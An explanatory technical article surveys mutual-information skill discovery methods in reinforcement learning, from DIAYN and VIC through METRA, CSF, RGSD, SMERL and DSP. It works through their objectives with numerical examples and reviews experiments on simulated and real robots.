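With a uniform prior, log p(z) is the same for every skill, and the policy cannot change it. The term still matters when the agent can end an episode early, as in the standard simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, where the episode ends if the robot falls over.

Without the −log p(z) term, the reward would be log q, which is never above zero. With two equally likely skills and q = 0.9, staying upright for 1,000 steps would earn a total of −105, while falling at once and ending the episode would earn about −0.1, so the best policy would be to fall. Subtracting log 0.5 at each step raises the total for staying upright from −105 to +588.

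Eysenbach and colleagues add that the subtraction gives dead ends the right value. If every skill breaks its sensors and ends in the same state, the discriminator can only guess, and the reward there is zero, as it is after an episode ends. They also write that the reward is never negative if the discriminator is better than chance, but this holds only if it is better than chance in every state. A skill that enters states typical of another skill can still receive a negative reward, and might gain by ending the episode.

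### How random actions push skills apart

Two skills can be distinguishable and still be nearly the same, since a good discriminator can tell them apart by a slight difference in state. The entropy term is meant to make such small differences too little to distinguish skills.

Suppose two skills each stay near a fixed spot, and their random actions scatter their positions along the line between the spots in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the spots are 40 cm apart, the best possible discriminator identifies the skill correctly 98% of the time. If greater randomness in the actions raises the standard deviation to 1 m, the discriminator is right only 58% of the time, and the spots have to be 4 m apart to bring it back to 98%.

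Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with five skills that steered a point around a square box, at three values of α. The lowest value gave little entropy, and the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unexplored. A medium value made each skill cover more of the box. A high value made the skills so random that the discriminator had difficulty telling them apart.

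*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that DIAYN relies on unguided exploration to produce variation, and that mutual information mainly organises that variation into skills. This fits the maze example, where the discriminator could only reward a difference that had already arisen by chance.

### The optimum on a grid

Eysenbach and colleagues state that, on a simple square grid, the unique optimum divides the cells evenly between the skills, with each skill spending equal time in all of its cells. With two skills, each would cover half the grid.

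Calling the even split the "unique" optimum is too strong, since a split into top and bottom halves scores the same as a split into left and right halves. The paper's proof also shows only that the even split is one optimum when the entropy term is left out. With the term at full weight, on a grid N cells wide, the even split scores within (log 4)/(2N) of the optimum, or 0.07 nats for a ten-by-ten grid.

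Without the entropy term there are many other optima. Two skills that each stay in their own corner are as easy to tell apart as two skills that each roam over half the grid, and both pairs reach the maximum of 0.69 nats. The entropy term favours roaming, because a skill in the middle of its region can choose all four directions equally, which gives ln 4 = 1.39 nats, while a skill that stays in a corner can choose only the two that push it against the walls, which gives 0.69. At α = 0.1 the preference is slight, with total scores of about 0.82 for roaming and 0.76 for staying in a corner.

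The entropy term also favours short borders, because a skill next to a border must avoid the moves that would cross it. On a ten-by-ten grid, a straight cut through the middle leaves 20 cells next to the border. Two interlocking combs with teeth one cell wide also divide the grid into 50 cells each, but they leave 90 cells next to the border, so the skills have to avoid certain moves almost everywhere.

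### Variational Intrinsic Control and the choice of prior

DIAYN's closest predecessor is *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016). In VIC, skills are called options, and each option has an extra action for stopping. VIC maximises the mutual information between the option and the state where it ends. The reward has the same form as DIAYN's, log q − log p, but the agent receives it only once, at the end. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) points out that VIC's classifier uses only the initial and final states. DIAYN scores every state, so a 1,000-step episode gives 1,000 rewards.

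VIC can also learn the prior, choosing an option more often when it has earned a high reward. Gregor and colleagues explain the idea with three options, one that always leads to state 1 and two that both lead to state 2. Choosing the three equally often gives a mutual information of 0.64 nats. Choosing the first half the time raises this to the maximum of 0.69, because the options lead to only two different states.

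A learned prior can leave most skills untrained. Eysenbach and colleagues added one to DIAYN, with each skill's probability proportional to exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the average of log q over the states the skill visits. If one skill has a typical q of 0.9 and another has 0.3, the first becomes three times as likely to be chosen. It then gets more training, while the other rarely has a chance to improve. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to the "Matthew effect", in which the rich get richer.

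"Diversity Is All You Need" measures the effect of learning the prior over skills, instead of fixing it, by the effective number of skills, exp(H[Z]), which is 50 when 50 skills are equally likely. On a simulated running robot and two simpler control tasks, with three training runs each, learning the prior reduced this number about tenfold. With the fixed prior, it stayed at 50 by definition. The comparison therefore shows that DIAYN kept practising all 50 skills, but it doesn't show that they all became different.

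This is also not quite a test of VIC as published. Gregor and colleagues say that the prior can be kept fixed, and they fixed it in their first experiment, where 30 equally likely options on a noisy grid learned to go to 30 different areas. Their other problems were that the algorithm failed with neural networks until they held the reward constant while the policy learned, and vice versa, and that it discouraged exploration, because the classifier could not yet recognise an option in a new state and so gave a low reward there. To avoid these problems, they wrote a second algorithm that has no separate options and instead infers the agent's individual actions from the final observation. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, it reached an average of 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 403 distinct end points.

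Skills are also lost under a learned prior partly because of the objective itself. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, write the mutual information as the average KL divergence between each skill's state distribution and the mean over all skills. If the prior can change, the optimum gives zero probability to any skill that is closer to the mean than another. They also prove that, apart from special cases, the optimum contains at most as many distinct skills as there are states. Better training would therefore not bring the missing skills back, just as better optimisation does not restore variety when a weak KL penalty makes a single answer optimal. Separately, the Matthew effect explains why a skill that could have become distinct never does.

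Fixing the prior can reduce mutual information, as Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove for a finite number of skills in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. In their example, skill 1 always leads to state B, while skill 2 leads to A or B with equal probability. The best prior chooses skill 2 only 40% of the time and gives 0.223 nats of mutual information, against 0.216 when both skills are equally likely. This 3% loss seems worth accepting to keep every skill in training.

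Ji and colleagues also recommend a continuous uniform prior, where z can be any point in a region. They show that this loses nothing, because the policy can assign a larger part of the region to behaviours that should be more common. In practice the choice is less clear. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) reports that DIAYN's developers found continuous skills performed worse, and it uses a compromise in which z is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

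### What the first experiments found

The 2018 experiments used small simulated systems, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The simplest was a hallway that opened into a large room. All the skills began in the hallway, where the discriminator could not tell them apart, and they learned to walk through it and spread out in the room. Skills can therefore share part of a route even though states are scored one at a time, because the policy maximises the total reward over the episode.

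Eysenbach and colleagues then trained 50 skills on each of two classic control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving base, and getting an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. Some skills solved each task without receiving its reward, and they did so in different ways. Some balanced the pole at different points along the track, and others kept it swinging. In the valley, most of the successful skills reversed first to gain speed, while others went forward first. Five training runs from different random seeds gave similar results.

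The main tests used three simulated robots called the half-cheetah, the hopper and the ant. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and scoot along on its nose. The one-legged hopper learned to hop in both directions, balance and dive. The ant has four legs and a state of 111 numbers. In five runs with 20 half-cheetah skills, the entropy of the actions levelled off early while the discriminator's score continued to rise, so the skills became easier to recognise without their actions becoming less random.

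The skills had mixed scores on the usual task of moving forward. Standard algorithms trained directly on that task reach 1,000 to 3,000 on the hopper, 1,000 to 5,000 on the half-cheetah and 700 to 2,000 on the ant. Many hopper and half-cheetah skills scored well, and some hopper skills earned at least 1,000. But a hopper can earn that much by standing still for the whole episode, so the score alone does not prove that a skill can hop.

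The ant did worst, learning to walk in many kinds of curve, turn in place and flip onto its back, but Eysenbach and colleagues report that none of its skills walked in a straight line. No skill scored above 1,000 by running forward, and an untrained ant that does nothing scores close to 1,000 because the task includes a bonus for surviving. The discriminator can recognise a curved path as easily as a straight one, so DIAYN's reward does not favour the straight one.

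Eysenbach and colleagues also compared DIAYN with VIME, which trains a single policy to explore. They scored both on running, jumping and moving away from the starting point. Some DIAYN skills did well on each task, while VIME did poorly on all three. This supports learning a collection of skills, but it compares the best of many skills with one policy, and someone has to score every skill to find the best.

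**Fine-tuning.** Pretrained skills also served as a starting point for learning a task. On the three robots, a network that started from a skill's weights learned the task faster than one of the same design that started from random weights. Eysenbach and colleagues don't count the pretraining in this comparison. They justify this by noting that interacting with an environment often takes almost no resources, while judging the results may take a person's time.

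In the hierarchical tests, a second policy chose which DIAYN skill to run. On a simple navigation task, it only needed to choose one skill to reach the goal. In a harder test, the half-cheetah had to get over boxes 25 cm high, placed every 3 m. The ant had to visit the corners of a 4 m square in order. It earned 1 point each time it came within half a metre of the next corner, up to 5 points. Eysenbach and colleagues report that DIAYN outperformed competitive baselines on most of the tasks where they reused its skills.

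The ant did better still when the discriminator's only input was the ant's centre of mass. With this change, the ant is rewarded for new locations but not for new postures, which suits a task about reaching places. But someone must know in advance which differences will matter, so DIAYN loses some of its generality.

DIAYN can also imitate an expert by using the discriminator to find the skill that best matches a demonstration. The demonstration records the states the expert visited, but not the actions. For each skill z, DIAYN multiplies q(z | s) over all these states, then picks the skill with the highest product. On the half-cheetah, this reproduced standing upright, a flip and a fall onto the face, but not a handstand. The method only chooses among existing skills, so it cannot reproduce a behaviour that DIAYN has not already learned.

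In a larger test with 600 demonstrations on the classic control tasks, DIAYN's chosen skills stayed closest to the demonstrations. A version with less entropy was slightly worse, and versions with a learned prior or with only 5 skills instead of 50 did poorly. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that high entropy and a fixed prior both helped DIAYN work in harder environments than those where VIC had worked. However, the demonstrations were skills from other DIAYN training runs, so the test measures how well one run covers the behaviours found by another, which is easier than copying a person.

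## Where distinguishability stops producing variety

DIAYN taught a half-cheetah to run, flip and scoot along on its nose, but its reward does not require such large differences. With 50 skills, a skill gets close to the maximum of ln 50, or 3.91 nats per step, as soon as the discriminator is fairly sure of it:

| Probability given to the right skill | Reward per step | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
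| 0.02 (a blind guess) | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 3.81 | 97% |
| 1 | 3.91 | 100% |

Raising the discriminator's confidence from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.105, however many skills there are.

The skills do not have to differ much for the discriminator to tell them apart. Skills that scattered by 10 cm needed a gap of 40 cm for 98% accuracy, so if a simulated robot can hold a pose to within a quarter of a centimetre, two poses one centimetre apart are enough for the same accuracy. Replacing the poses with two different gaits could raise that accuracy by at most two percentage points.

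*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces this limit to a property of mutual information, which stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states. If two robots walk 10 m in opposite directions, shrinking the whole scene to a thousandth of its size does not change the mutual information. DIAYN's entropy bonus means skills must be further apart to be distinguishable, but it doesn't reward any distance beyond that.

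DIAYN can still find gaits, but it doesn't reward them more than poses, so the result depends heavily on what the agent happens to try.

### New states earn less than familiar ones

The reward can also discourage an agent from exploring, as Gregor and colleagues had noticed with VIC. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) analysed an agent with N discrete skills and perfect estimates of all the probabilities. A familiar state can earn up to log N, while a state that no skill has visited earns 0, because the agent can't infer from it which skill is running. With 50 skills, spending 100 steps in unvisited states can therefore reduce the total reward by up to 391 nats. If one skill later takes over those states, each step there earns at most 3.91 nats, no more than a well-separated skill already earned in familiar states.

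They tested this in two-dimensional mazes, where the agent sees its position and chooses how to move. In a maze of rooms joined by narrow openings, most skills learned by existing methods stayed in the first room. A policy with random weights visited the same states, so training had only divided up the places the agent could reach by chance. One of the two methods tested was DIAYN without its entropy bonus, so this experiment alone does not show how the full method would perform.

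Campos and colleagues' alternative, EDL, keeps the mutual information objective but splits the work into three stages:

1. Collect states from everywhere the skills should reach, ideally in equal numbers.
2. Train a network to compress each of these states into one of N codes and to reconstruct the state from its code. Each code becomes a skill z, and the network supplies q(s | z), the probability of a state given the skill.
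3. Train the policy with the reward log q(s | z).

The second stage ends before the policy starts to learn, so the reward no longer depends on where the policy has already been. Campos and colleagues use a Gaussian for q(s | z), so the reward falls with the squared distance from the centre of the skill's region, and each skill in effect learns to go to that centre.

In a simple maze, EDL's skills spread over the whole area, while the older methods never reached the right-hand side. Moving the starting point from the middle of a corridor to its left end completely changed the skills the older methods found, but hardly affected EDL's. A user could also confine all the skills to one half of a maze by restricting the first stage to that half.

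The maze with narrow openings was harder. The first stage's exploration algorithm could not cover it, so Campos and colleagues supplied the valid states themselves. The third stage also needed an extra technique, because straight-line distance ignores walls and the policy got stuck near the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. EDL therefore shows that a mutual information objective is compatible with wide coverage if exploration is handled separately, but not how that exploration should be done.

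In *Direct then Diffuse*, Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues introduce UPSIDE, which builds up exploration in short stretches. Each policy first heads for a region and then moves randomly around it, and the discriminator scores only the random part. UPSIDE looks for the largest number of policies that the discriminator can recognise with at least a set probability. Better recognition beyond this threshold doesn't improve the objective, so the only way to improve it is to add another policy. New policies start where earlier ones end, forming a tree that grows outwards from the starting point. Kamienny and colleagues prove that, for a suitable threshold, their objective is still a lower bound on the mutual information, and they report better exploration than earlier methods in navigation and control tasks.

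### Unfamiliar states and uncertain discriminators

The zero reward for new states assumes that the discriminator gives every skill equal probability when it has no information about a state. In practice, the discriminator is a neural network, which may assign high probability to the wrong skill in a state unlike any in its training data. With 50 skills, a probability of 0.001 for the right skill gives a reward of −3.0, so the agent learns to avoid the state before the discriminator has learned to classify it.

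The discriminator can assign a low probability to the correct skill because several skills share a state or because it has had too little training data from that state. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse et al., 2021) introduced DISDAIN, which separates the two cases by training several discriminators. It adds a bonus for states where their predictions differ, equal to the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

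Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. In a new state, one discriminator gives skill 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their average is an even split, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the bonus is the difference, 0.368 nats. In a familiar state that both skills visit, both discriminators predict an even split and the bonus is zero. As the agent revisits the new state, the discriminators learn to agree and its bonus disappears too.

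*Divide, Discover, Deploy* credits this approach with better state coverage. The bonus offsets the penalty on unfamiliar states but leaves the log N limit in place. Once the discriminators agree, two poses can again earn as much reward as two gaits.

### How many skills the optimum contains

Better exploration would still not produce a skill for every task. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues study the exact optimum by treating each policy's state distribution as a point. Like occupancy measures, these points form a shape with flat sides, and for any reward that depends only on the state, some corner is optimal. They prove that every skill in the optimal set lies at a corner and is therefore the best policy for some reward. But the set generally leaves out many corners.

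An environment with three states and three actions shows how this happens. Each action sends the agent to a random state, with the same probabilities wherever the agent is:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The optimal set has two skills, "always A" and "always B", each used half the time. Their average state distribution is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and each skill has a KL divergence of 0.310 nats from it. "Always C" has a divergence of only 0.154, so including it would lower the mutual information. If a later task rewards the agent for being in state 3, "always C" earns 0.30 per step, while the best learned skill earns 0.10.

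The limit of one distinct skill per state comes from counting equations and unknowns. All skills in the optimal set must be equally far from the average distribution. With S states, the average has S − 1 free numbers, because its probabilities add up to 1, and the common distance brings the total to S unknowns. Each skill adds one equation, so S skills normally determine all the unknowns, and a further skill would fit only by coincidence. An environment with eight states and four actions may have up to 4^8 = 65,536 corners, but the optimum contains at most eight distinct skills, so asking for more produces duplicates.

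The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the return is discounted over an endless episode.
- Policies depend only on the current state and the skill, and rewards depend only on the state.
- Training finds the exact optimum and can choose how often to use each skill.
- Skills do not have to share network weights.
- For the limit of S skills, no more than S corners happen to be equally far from the average.

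DIAYN meets few of these conditions. It fixes the probability of each skill, uses one network for all skills, and usually works with continuous states, where a limit equal to the number of states means little. The omission of useful policies matters more in practice, because the three-state example does not depend on the limit.

In favour of these methods, Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the average state distribution of the optimal skills is the best starting point for an unknown task, when starting points are judged by their worst case and moving away from the start is penalised. The proof assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly, without first learning which actions would produce the change. They themselves call this model of learning unrealistic.

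### Rewarding distance

If the trouble is that mutual information ignores distance, an obvious remedy is to reward distance. Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), an earlier method, does so with a network φ that maps each state to a point in a small space. A skill z is a direction in that space, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The dot product is large when the step is long and points in the direction of z. Without a constraint, φ could magnify every step, so LSD requires ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y. The policy can then increase its reward only by moving further.

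Straight-line distance treats all parts of the state alike, so a robot arm next to an object can cover a large distance just by waving its gripper. Park and colleagues found that both LSD and DIAYN ignored the object. Their method, Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), measures how unusual each step is under the current skills. It predicts the next state with a bell curve and divides each deviation by the usual spread before squaring it. If the gripper's movements typically vary by 2 cm per step and the object's by 0.1 cm, moving the object 1 cm further than predicted counts 400 times as much as moving the gripper 1 cm further. As the skills get better at pushing the object, such movements become common and count for less. CSD learned to push the object in many directions without anyone specifying that the object mattered.

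Neither straight-line distance nor CSD's bell curve suits camera images, where a small movement can change many pixels. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance in time instead, as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. METRA keeps LSD's reward and replaces its constraint with

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart.

In k steps, the agent can then move at most a distance of k in the small space. Over an episode, the rewards add up to (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z, because the intermediate positions cancel.

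Suppose two skills start in the middle of a long corridor and have 100 steps. For METRA, φ is the cell number and z is +1 for one skill and −1 for the other.

| What the two skills do | DIAYN's total reward, per skill | METRA's total reward, per skill |
|---|---|---|
| Take one step in opposite directions, then stand still | 69 | 1 |
| Walk 100 cells in opposite directions | 69 | 100 |

METRA derives this reward from a version of mutual information that replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance. To make the calculation practical, it considers only the final state and treats each skill as a single direction.

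Since φ has only a few dimensions, it must omit most of the state, and it does best by keeping whatever takes longest to change. An ant-shaped robot can reach almost any leg position within a few steps but needs many to cross a room, so a two-dimensional φ encodes the robot's location on the floor. METRA can also use the map to reach a given goal g without further training, by choosing the skill that points from φ(s) to φ(g).

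Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated tasks, usually with eight training runs each. The ant and the half-cheetah received their joint positions and velocities as numbers. A quadruped, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only 64-by-64-pixel images. For the walking robots, coverage meant how much ground the skills reached, and in the kitchen it meant how many of six tasks they completed by accident. METRA had the best coverage in most of the tasks, and it was the only method that learned to move around as the quadruped or the humanoid. DIAYN, this time with its entropy bonus, left large areas unexplored. Methods that only seek new states did too, even when the comparison counted every state they visited during training. These state-seeking methods could keep finding new combinations of joint angles while staying in the same place.

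These results are strong, but they mostly measure travel, which METRA's reward favours. A robot that can run in every direction with the same gait gets excellent coverage. More varied behaviour, such as backflips and static poses, appeared when Park and colleagues used a set of separate skills instead of continuous directions. The robots that learned from images also had help from the floor, whose colour changed gradually from place to place and showed them where they were.

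METRA has trouble with one-way moves too. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 steps to climb back, φ has to place the top and bottom at most one unit apart, because the shorter of the two times limits the distance between them.

### Whether mutual information explains METRA after all

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's success does not depend on the Wasserstein distance. They argue first that METRA's code does not enforce its own constraint. The code uses a single penalty weight for all pairs of neighbouring states, so it limits only the average squared step length. On the ant, that average was 0.988 over 10,000 steps, close to the predicted value of 1, but many individual steps were longer than the constraint allows.

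With the constraint in this weaker form, the objective for φ is approximately a standard lower bound on the mutual information between skills and steps. The first part of the bound rewards φ for making each step point towards the skill that produced it, and the second part penalises steps that also match other skills. Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's objective for φ with this bound and got the same coverage on the ant.

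METRA's policy, however, receives only the first part. The simplest case, in which a skill is either +1 or −1, shows how much this matters. If a step covers a distance x in the skill's direction, the full bound gives a reward of x − ln cosh x, while METRA gives x:

| Distance x | Full mutual information bound | METRA's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3 |

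The full bound levels off at ln 2, the same maximum as DIAYN's reward with two skills. Leaving out the second part of the bound removes this limit.

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It learns φ from the full bound and trains the policy with METRA's reward. CSF matched the best earlier coverage in four of six tasks, with ten runs per task. It did better than METRA with a robot arm that moves objects in a bin, and worse with the quadruped. On goal-reaching tasks, it was ahead on the ant and slightly behind on the quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen.

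When Zheng and colleagues put the second part of the bound back into the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover useful skills on the ant. It also failed when they replaced the dot product with other ways of comparing steps and skills. The paper is therefore convincing that METRA does not need the Wasserstein distance, but less convincing that mutual information explains METRA's success. They describe the policy's objective as mutual information minus a second mutual information term, and subtracting that term makes the agent explore. A policy trained on plain mutual information still does badly in their own experiment.

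### A real robot with four legs

Maximising distance suits a robot's position, which can change without limit, but is less suited to its tilt, which cannot. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* therefore splits the state into parts and lets the user choose a method for each. On the four-legged robot ANYmal-D, it used METRA's reward for position and DIAYN's for turning speed. The table compares this mixture with simpler choices in simulation. Spread measures how much the skills differ in the states they visit. The last column gives the success rate on a later task, in which a second policy used the skills to cross rough ground to a goal up to 15 m away.

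| Method | Spread in position | Spread in turning | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, state not split | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
| METRA, state not split | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| DIAYN for each part | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| METRA for each part | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |
| Hand-designed walking controller | – | – | 87% |

The mixture is the only choice that does well in both spread columns, though it is the best in neither. Both matter because the robot had to reach a position and face the right way. The success rates are rough, with standard deviations above 40 percentage points for the top two.

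This required a lot of prior knowledge. Besides splitting the state and choosing the methods, the user supplied a "style" reward for a stable standing posture, penalties for high joint speeds and forces, and a description of the robot's symmetries. Without the style reward, the robot's thighs made forbidden contact in 4.04% of steps, against 0.03% with it, and the discriminator also recognised the turning skills more often.

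Training used the symmetries by adding mirrored copies of each recorded step, so that a skill for turning left had a counterpart for turning right. This made the skills more balanced and easier for a person to use, but it did not speed up learning and often lowered the scores of the parts trained with METRA.

Distinguishable skills also caused an unexpected problem. If an operator changed z in the middle of an episode, the robot carried on as before, probably because the state already revealed which skill was running and the policy could ignore z. Changing z several times in each training episode fixed this, and the skills then worked on the real robot without further training. An operator could combine them, for example by making the robot duck while turning.

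Harder behaviours did not appear. When the state included the position of a box, the robot rarely learned to walk up to the box and push it, and mostly moved it by ramming it. It did not learn to avoid obstacles either. The symmetry rule also suppressed one useful behaviour, lifting a single foot.

### A humanoid with 69 controls

A humanoid body can move in many ways, most of them useless. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid with 69 action values and 359 observed values. METRA made its arms, legs and head move independently and at random, and DIAYN did not find meaningful movements either. These skills may well be diverse, but it is hard to think of a task that needs them.

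Their method, RGSD, starts from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the humanoid moves at all, RGSD trains an encoder that assigns each body state a direction μ(s). States from the same recording get nearly the same direction, and states from different recordings get different ones. The encoder then takes the place of DIAYN's discriminator, and the reward becomes

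r = C + κ μ(s) · z,

where C and κ are constants. If z is the direction of a recording, the policy earns most by imitating that recording. If z lies between recordings, the policy has to find a movement that the encoder places there. Training alternates between the two cases and starts episodes from recorded poses.

This reward has a maximum, like DIAYN's, but the encoder now determines what a skill must do to reach it. The encoder assigns nearly the same direction to two nearly identical poses, so they cannot both score highly for very different values of z.

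Rho and colleagues also tried to build RGSD on METRA, but found that METRA cannot represent repeated movements. After a full walking cycle, the body is back in its original pose. Since the humanoid's observations describe the body relative to itself, φ(last state) − φ(first state) is zero and so is the total reward. Adding the humanoid's location or a clock to the state did not help, because φ then represented little else. DIAYN has an advantage here because its reward scores each state separately and does not depend on distance, so a skill can earn it throughout a repeated movement.

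The recordings contained one sidestep, to the right, but RGSD learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts. It also learned to punch targets in other places from a recorded punch at a fixed target. A user can control how closely the motion follows a recording by sampling z from a narrower or wider range around the recording's direction.

In a later task, the humanoid had to reach a random goal while moving in a given style. RGSD was the only method that reliably kept to the style. When told to move backwards to a goal in front of it, the humanoid trained with RGSD took a long detour so that it could keep moving backwards, while one trained with Meta-Motivo, a leading imitation method, walked forwards. The results were more even when the humanoid imitated the recordings themselves. RGSD followed the exact movements more closely in four of the five groups, but Meta-Motivo's movements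 scored as more natural in four of the five on a standard statistical measure. RGSD's new skills are mostly variations on single recordings, and Rho and colleagues leave combinations such as walking while punching to future work.

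## Adding diversity without giving up the task reward

Recordings of people are one way to keep skills useful. Where the agent has a task, the task's own reward can serve the same purpose. The simplest method adds DIAYN's diversity reward to the task reward r with a weight β, so that each step earns

r + β log q(z | s).

DIAYN's constant log p(z) is left out because it makes no difference between episodes of equal length.

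Suppose a robot already has one skill that runs, and its second skill could become either of two policies. One makes the robot run almost the same way as the first skill. It earns a task reward of 2 per step, and the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.6. The other makes the robot lie on its back and wave its legs. It earns no task reward, but the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.99.

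| β | Score per step, running | Score per step, lying on its back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.74 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −3.11 | −0.10 |

Lying down scores higher than running once β exceeds about 4. This threshold scales with the task reward, so multiplying every task reward by ten raises it to about 40. It also depends on the stage of training. A half-trained runner that earns only 0.2 per step scores lower than lying down at β = 0.4, so a β that would be harmless later can stop the robot from ever learning to run.

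### A bonus for policies that are already good

SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning) is the training method that Kumar and colleagues proposed together with K-shot adaptation. Its aim is to make the skills as distinguishable as possible while every skill's return stays within ε of the best possible return, R*. In practice it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary soft actor-critic agent on the task and use its return as R*.
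2. Draw a skill z, run it for one episode and add up the task rewards to get its return R.
3. If R is at least R* − ε, give each step of the episode the reward r + α(log q(z | s) − log p(z)). Otherwise give it only r.
4. Update the policy and the discriminator, and return to step 2.

In the example above, with 1,000 steps per episode and ε set to 10% of the best return, the runner's return of 2,000 qualifies for the bonus. The policy on its back has a return of zero, so it never receives the bonus, however large α is.

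The switch can work against diversity when the bonus is negative. With two skills and α = 10, a probability of 0.3 gives the runner a bonus of −5.1 per step. If the runner slows from 2 to 1.79 per step, its return drops just below the threshold, the negative bonus is removed and its score rises.

Kumar and colleagues also describe which environment changes their method should handle. The best policy for the changed environment must have a return within ε of R* in the original and follow the same trajectories in both. A rock in the upper corridor of the small maze meets both conditions, because the lower route was already optimal and never touches the rock. They prove that every deterministic policy within ε of the best is optimal for some environment of this kind, so an agent that had learned all such policies would have an optimal policy for every such change. The guarantee requires at least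 as many skills as there are near-optimal policies, and the main experiments used five skills.

In those experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained three simulated robots. A half-cheetah had to reach a goal, and a walker and a hopper had to move at a set speed. After training, they put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for a few time steps or switched off some of the motors. They used K-shot adaptation to choose one of the five policies, then measured its average return over five more episodes. Averaged over three training runs, SMERL did at least as well as soft actor-critic with either one policy or five in all nine combinations of robot and disturbance. Under the largest disturbances, every method usually failed.

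Some of this gain came from having several policies to try. Five policies trained without a diversity reward beat a single policy in every combination except the half-cheetah with an obstacle. The plain sum of the two rewards did about as well as SMERL or worse, except on the walker with failed motors and, to some extent, the walker with an obstacle. The diversity reward worked best with a weight of 0.5 in the plain sum and 10 in SMERL, so the switch let the robots train with a bonus twenty times as large.

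The returns of the individual policies show when the choice between them mattered. These are for one training run of the half-cheetah, where values closer to zero are better:

| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
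| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 3 was the worst without a disturbance and by far the best at a force of 500. Its return without a disturbance was well below policy 5's, so the switch had not kept all five skills within 10% of the best one. A stricter method might have lost policy 3, the most useful alternative. In the obstacle test, policy 5 was the best at every height, so the robot gained nothing from being able to change policies.

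### Distance between policies, with a floor on return

SMERL still relies on a discriminator, whose reward hardly increases once two skills are distinguishable. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) compares the policies' average behaviour instead. It describes each state by a list of features φ, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. A policy's successor features ψ are the average of φ over the states it visits in the long run. If φ just marks which state the agent is in, ψ is the state visitation distribution.

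Their algorithm, Diverse Successive Policies (DSP), trains one policy at a time:

1. Train the first policy on the task reward alone and record its average reward v* and its features ψ¹.
2. Give each state the diversity reward min over k of −φ(s) · ψᵏ, where k runs over the earlier policies. The reward is lowest in states that resemble the usual behaviour of one of them.
3. Train a new policy to maximise this reward while keeping its average task reward at or above 0.9v*.
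4. Record the new policy's features and return to step 2.

In the two-corridor maze, the upper route gives ψ¹ a value of 0.2 in each of its five cells. Taking that route again would give an average diversity reward of −0.2 per time step, whereas the lower route averages −0.08 because it shares only the start and the goal with the upper route.

DSP enforces the floor in step 3 by adjusting the weights of the two rewards during training. When the task reward falls below the floor, its weight rises, and when the policy is safely above the floor, weight shifts to the diversity reward. Users therefore don't have to guess a fixed β that suits both the beginning and the end of training.

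The test tasks were standing and walking with a simulated two-legged walker, and standing with a simulated dog. Without a diversity reward, the dog always stood on four legs, but with one it learned several ways of standing on three, all with at least 94% of the first policy's reward. The walker learned to stand on either leg, to spread its legs and to stamp. Zahavy and colleagues report that all but one of the walker's policies met the 90% floor, but four others narrowly missed it in the standing task. The seven later policies in that task reached 88, 89, 95, 89, 89, 53 and 101% of the first one's reward.

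They also tried a discriminator-style reward in the same algorithm, and it produced less variety. They suggest that policies trained on the task reward alone already differ enough for a discriminator to recognise them, so the discriminator reward does little to push them further apart. This is the same saturation problem, now with a task reward. The evidence is weak because they judged variety only by watching videos and did not repeat the training runs.

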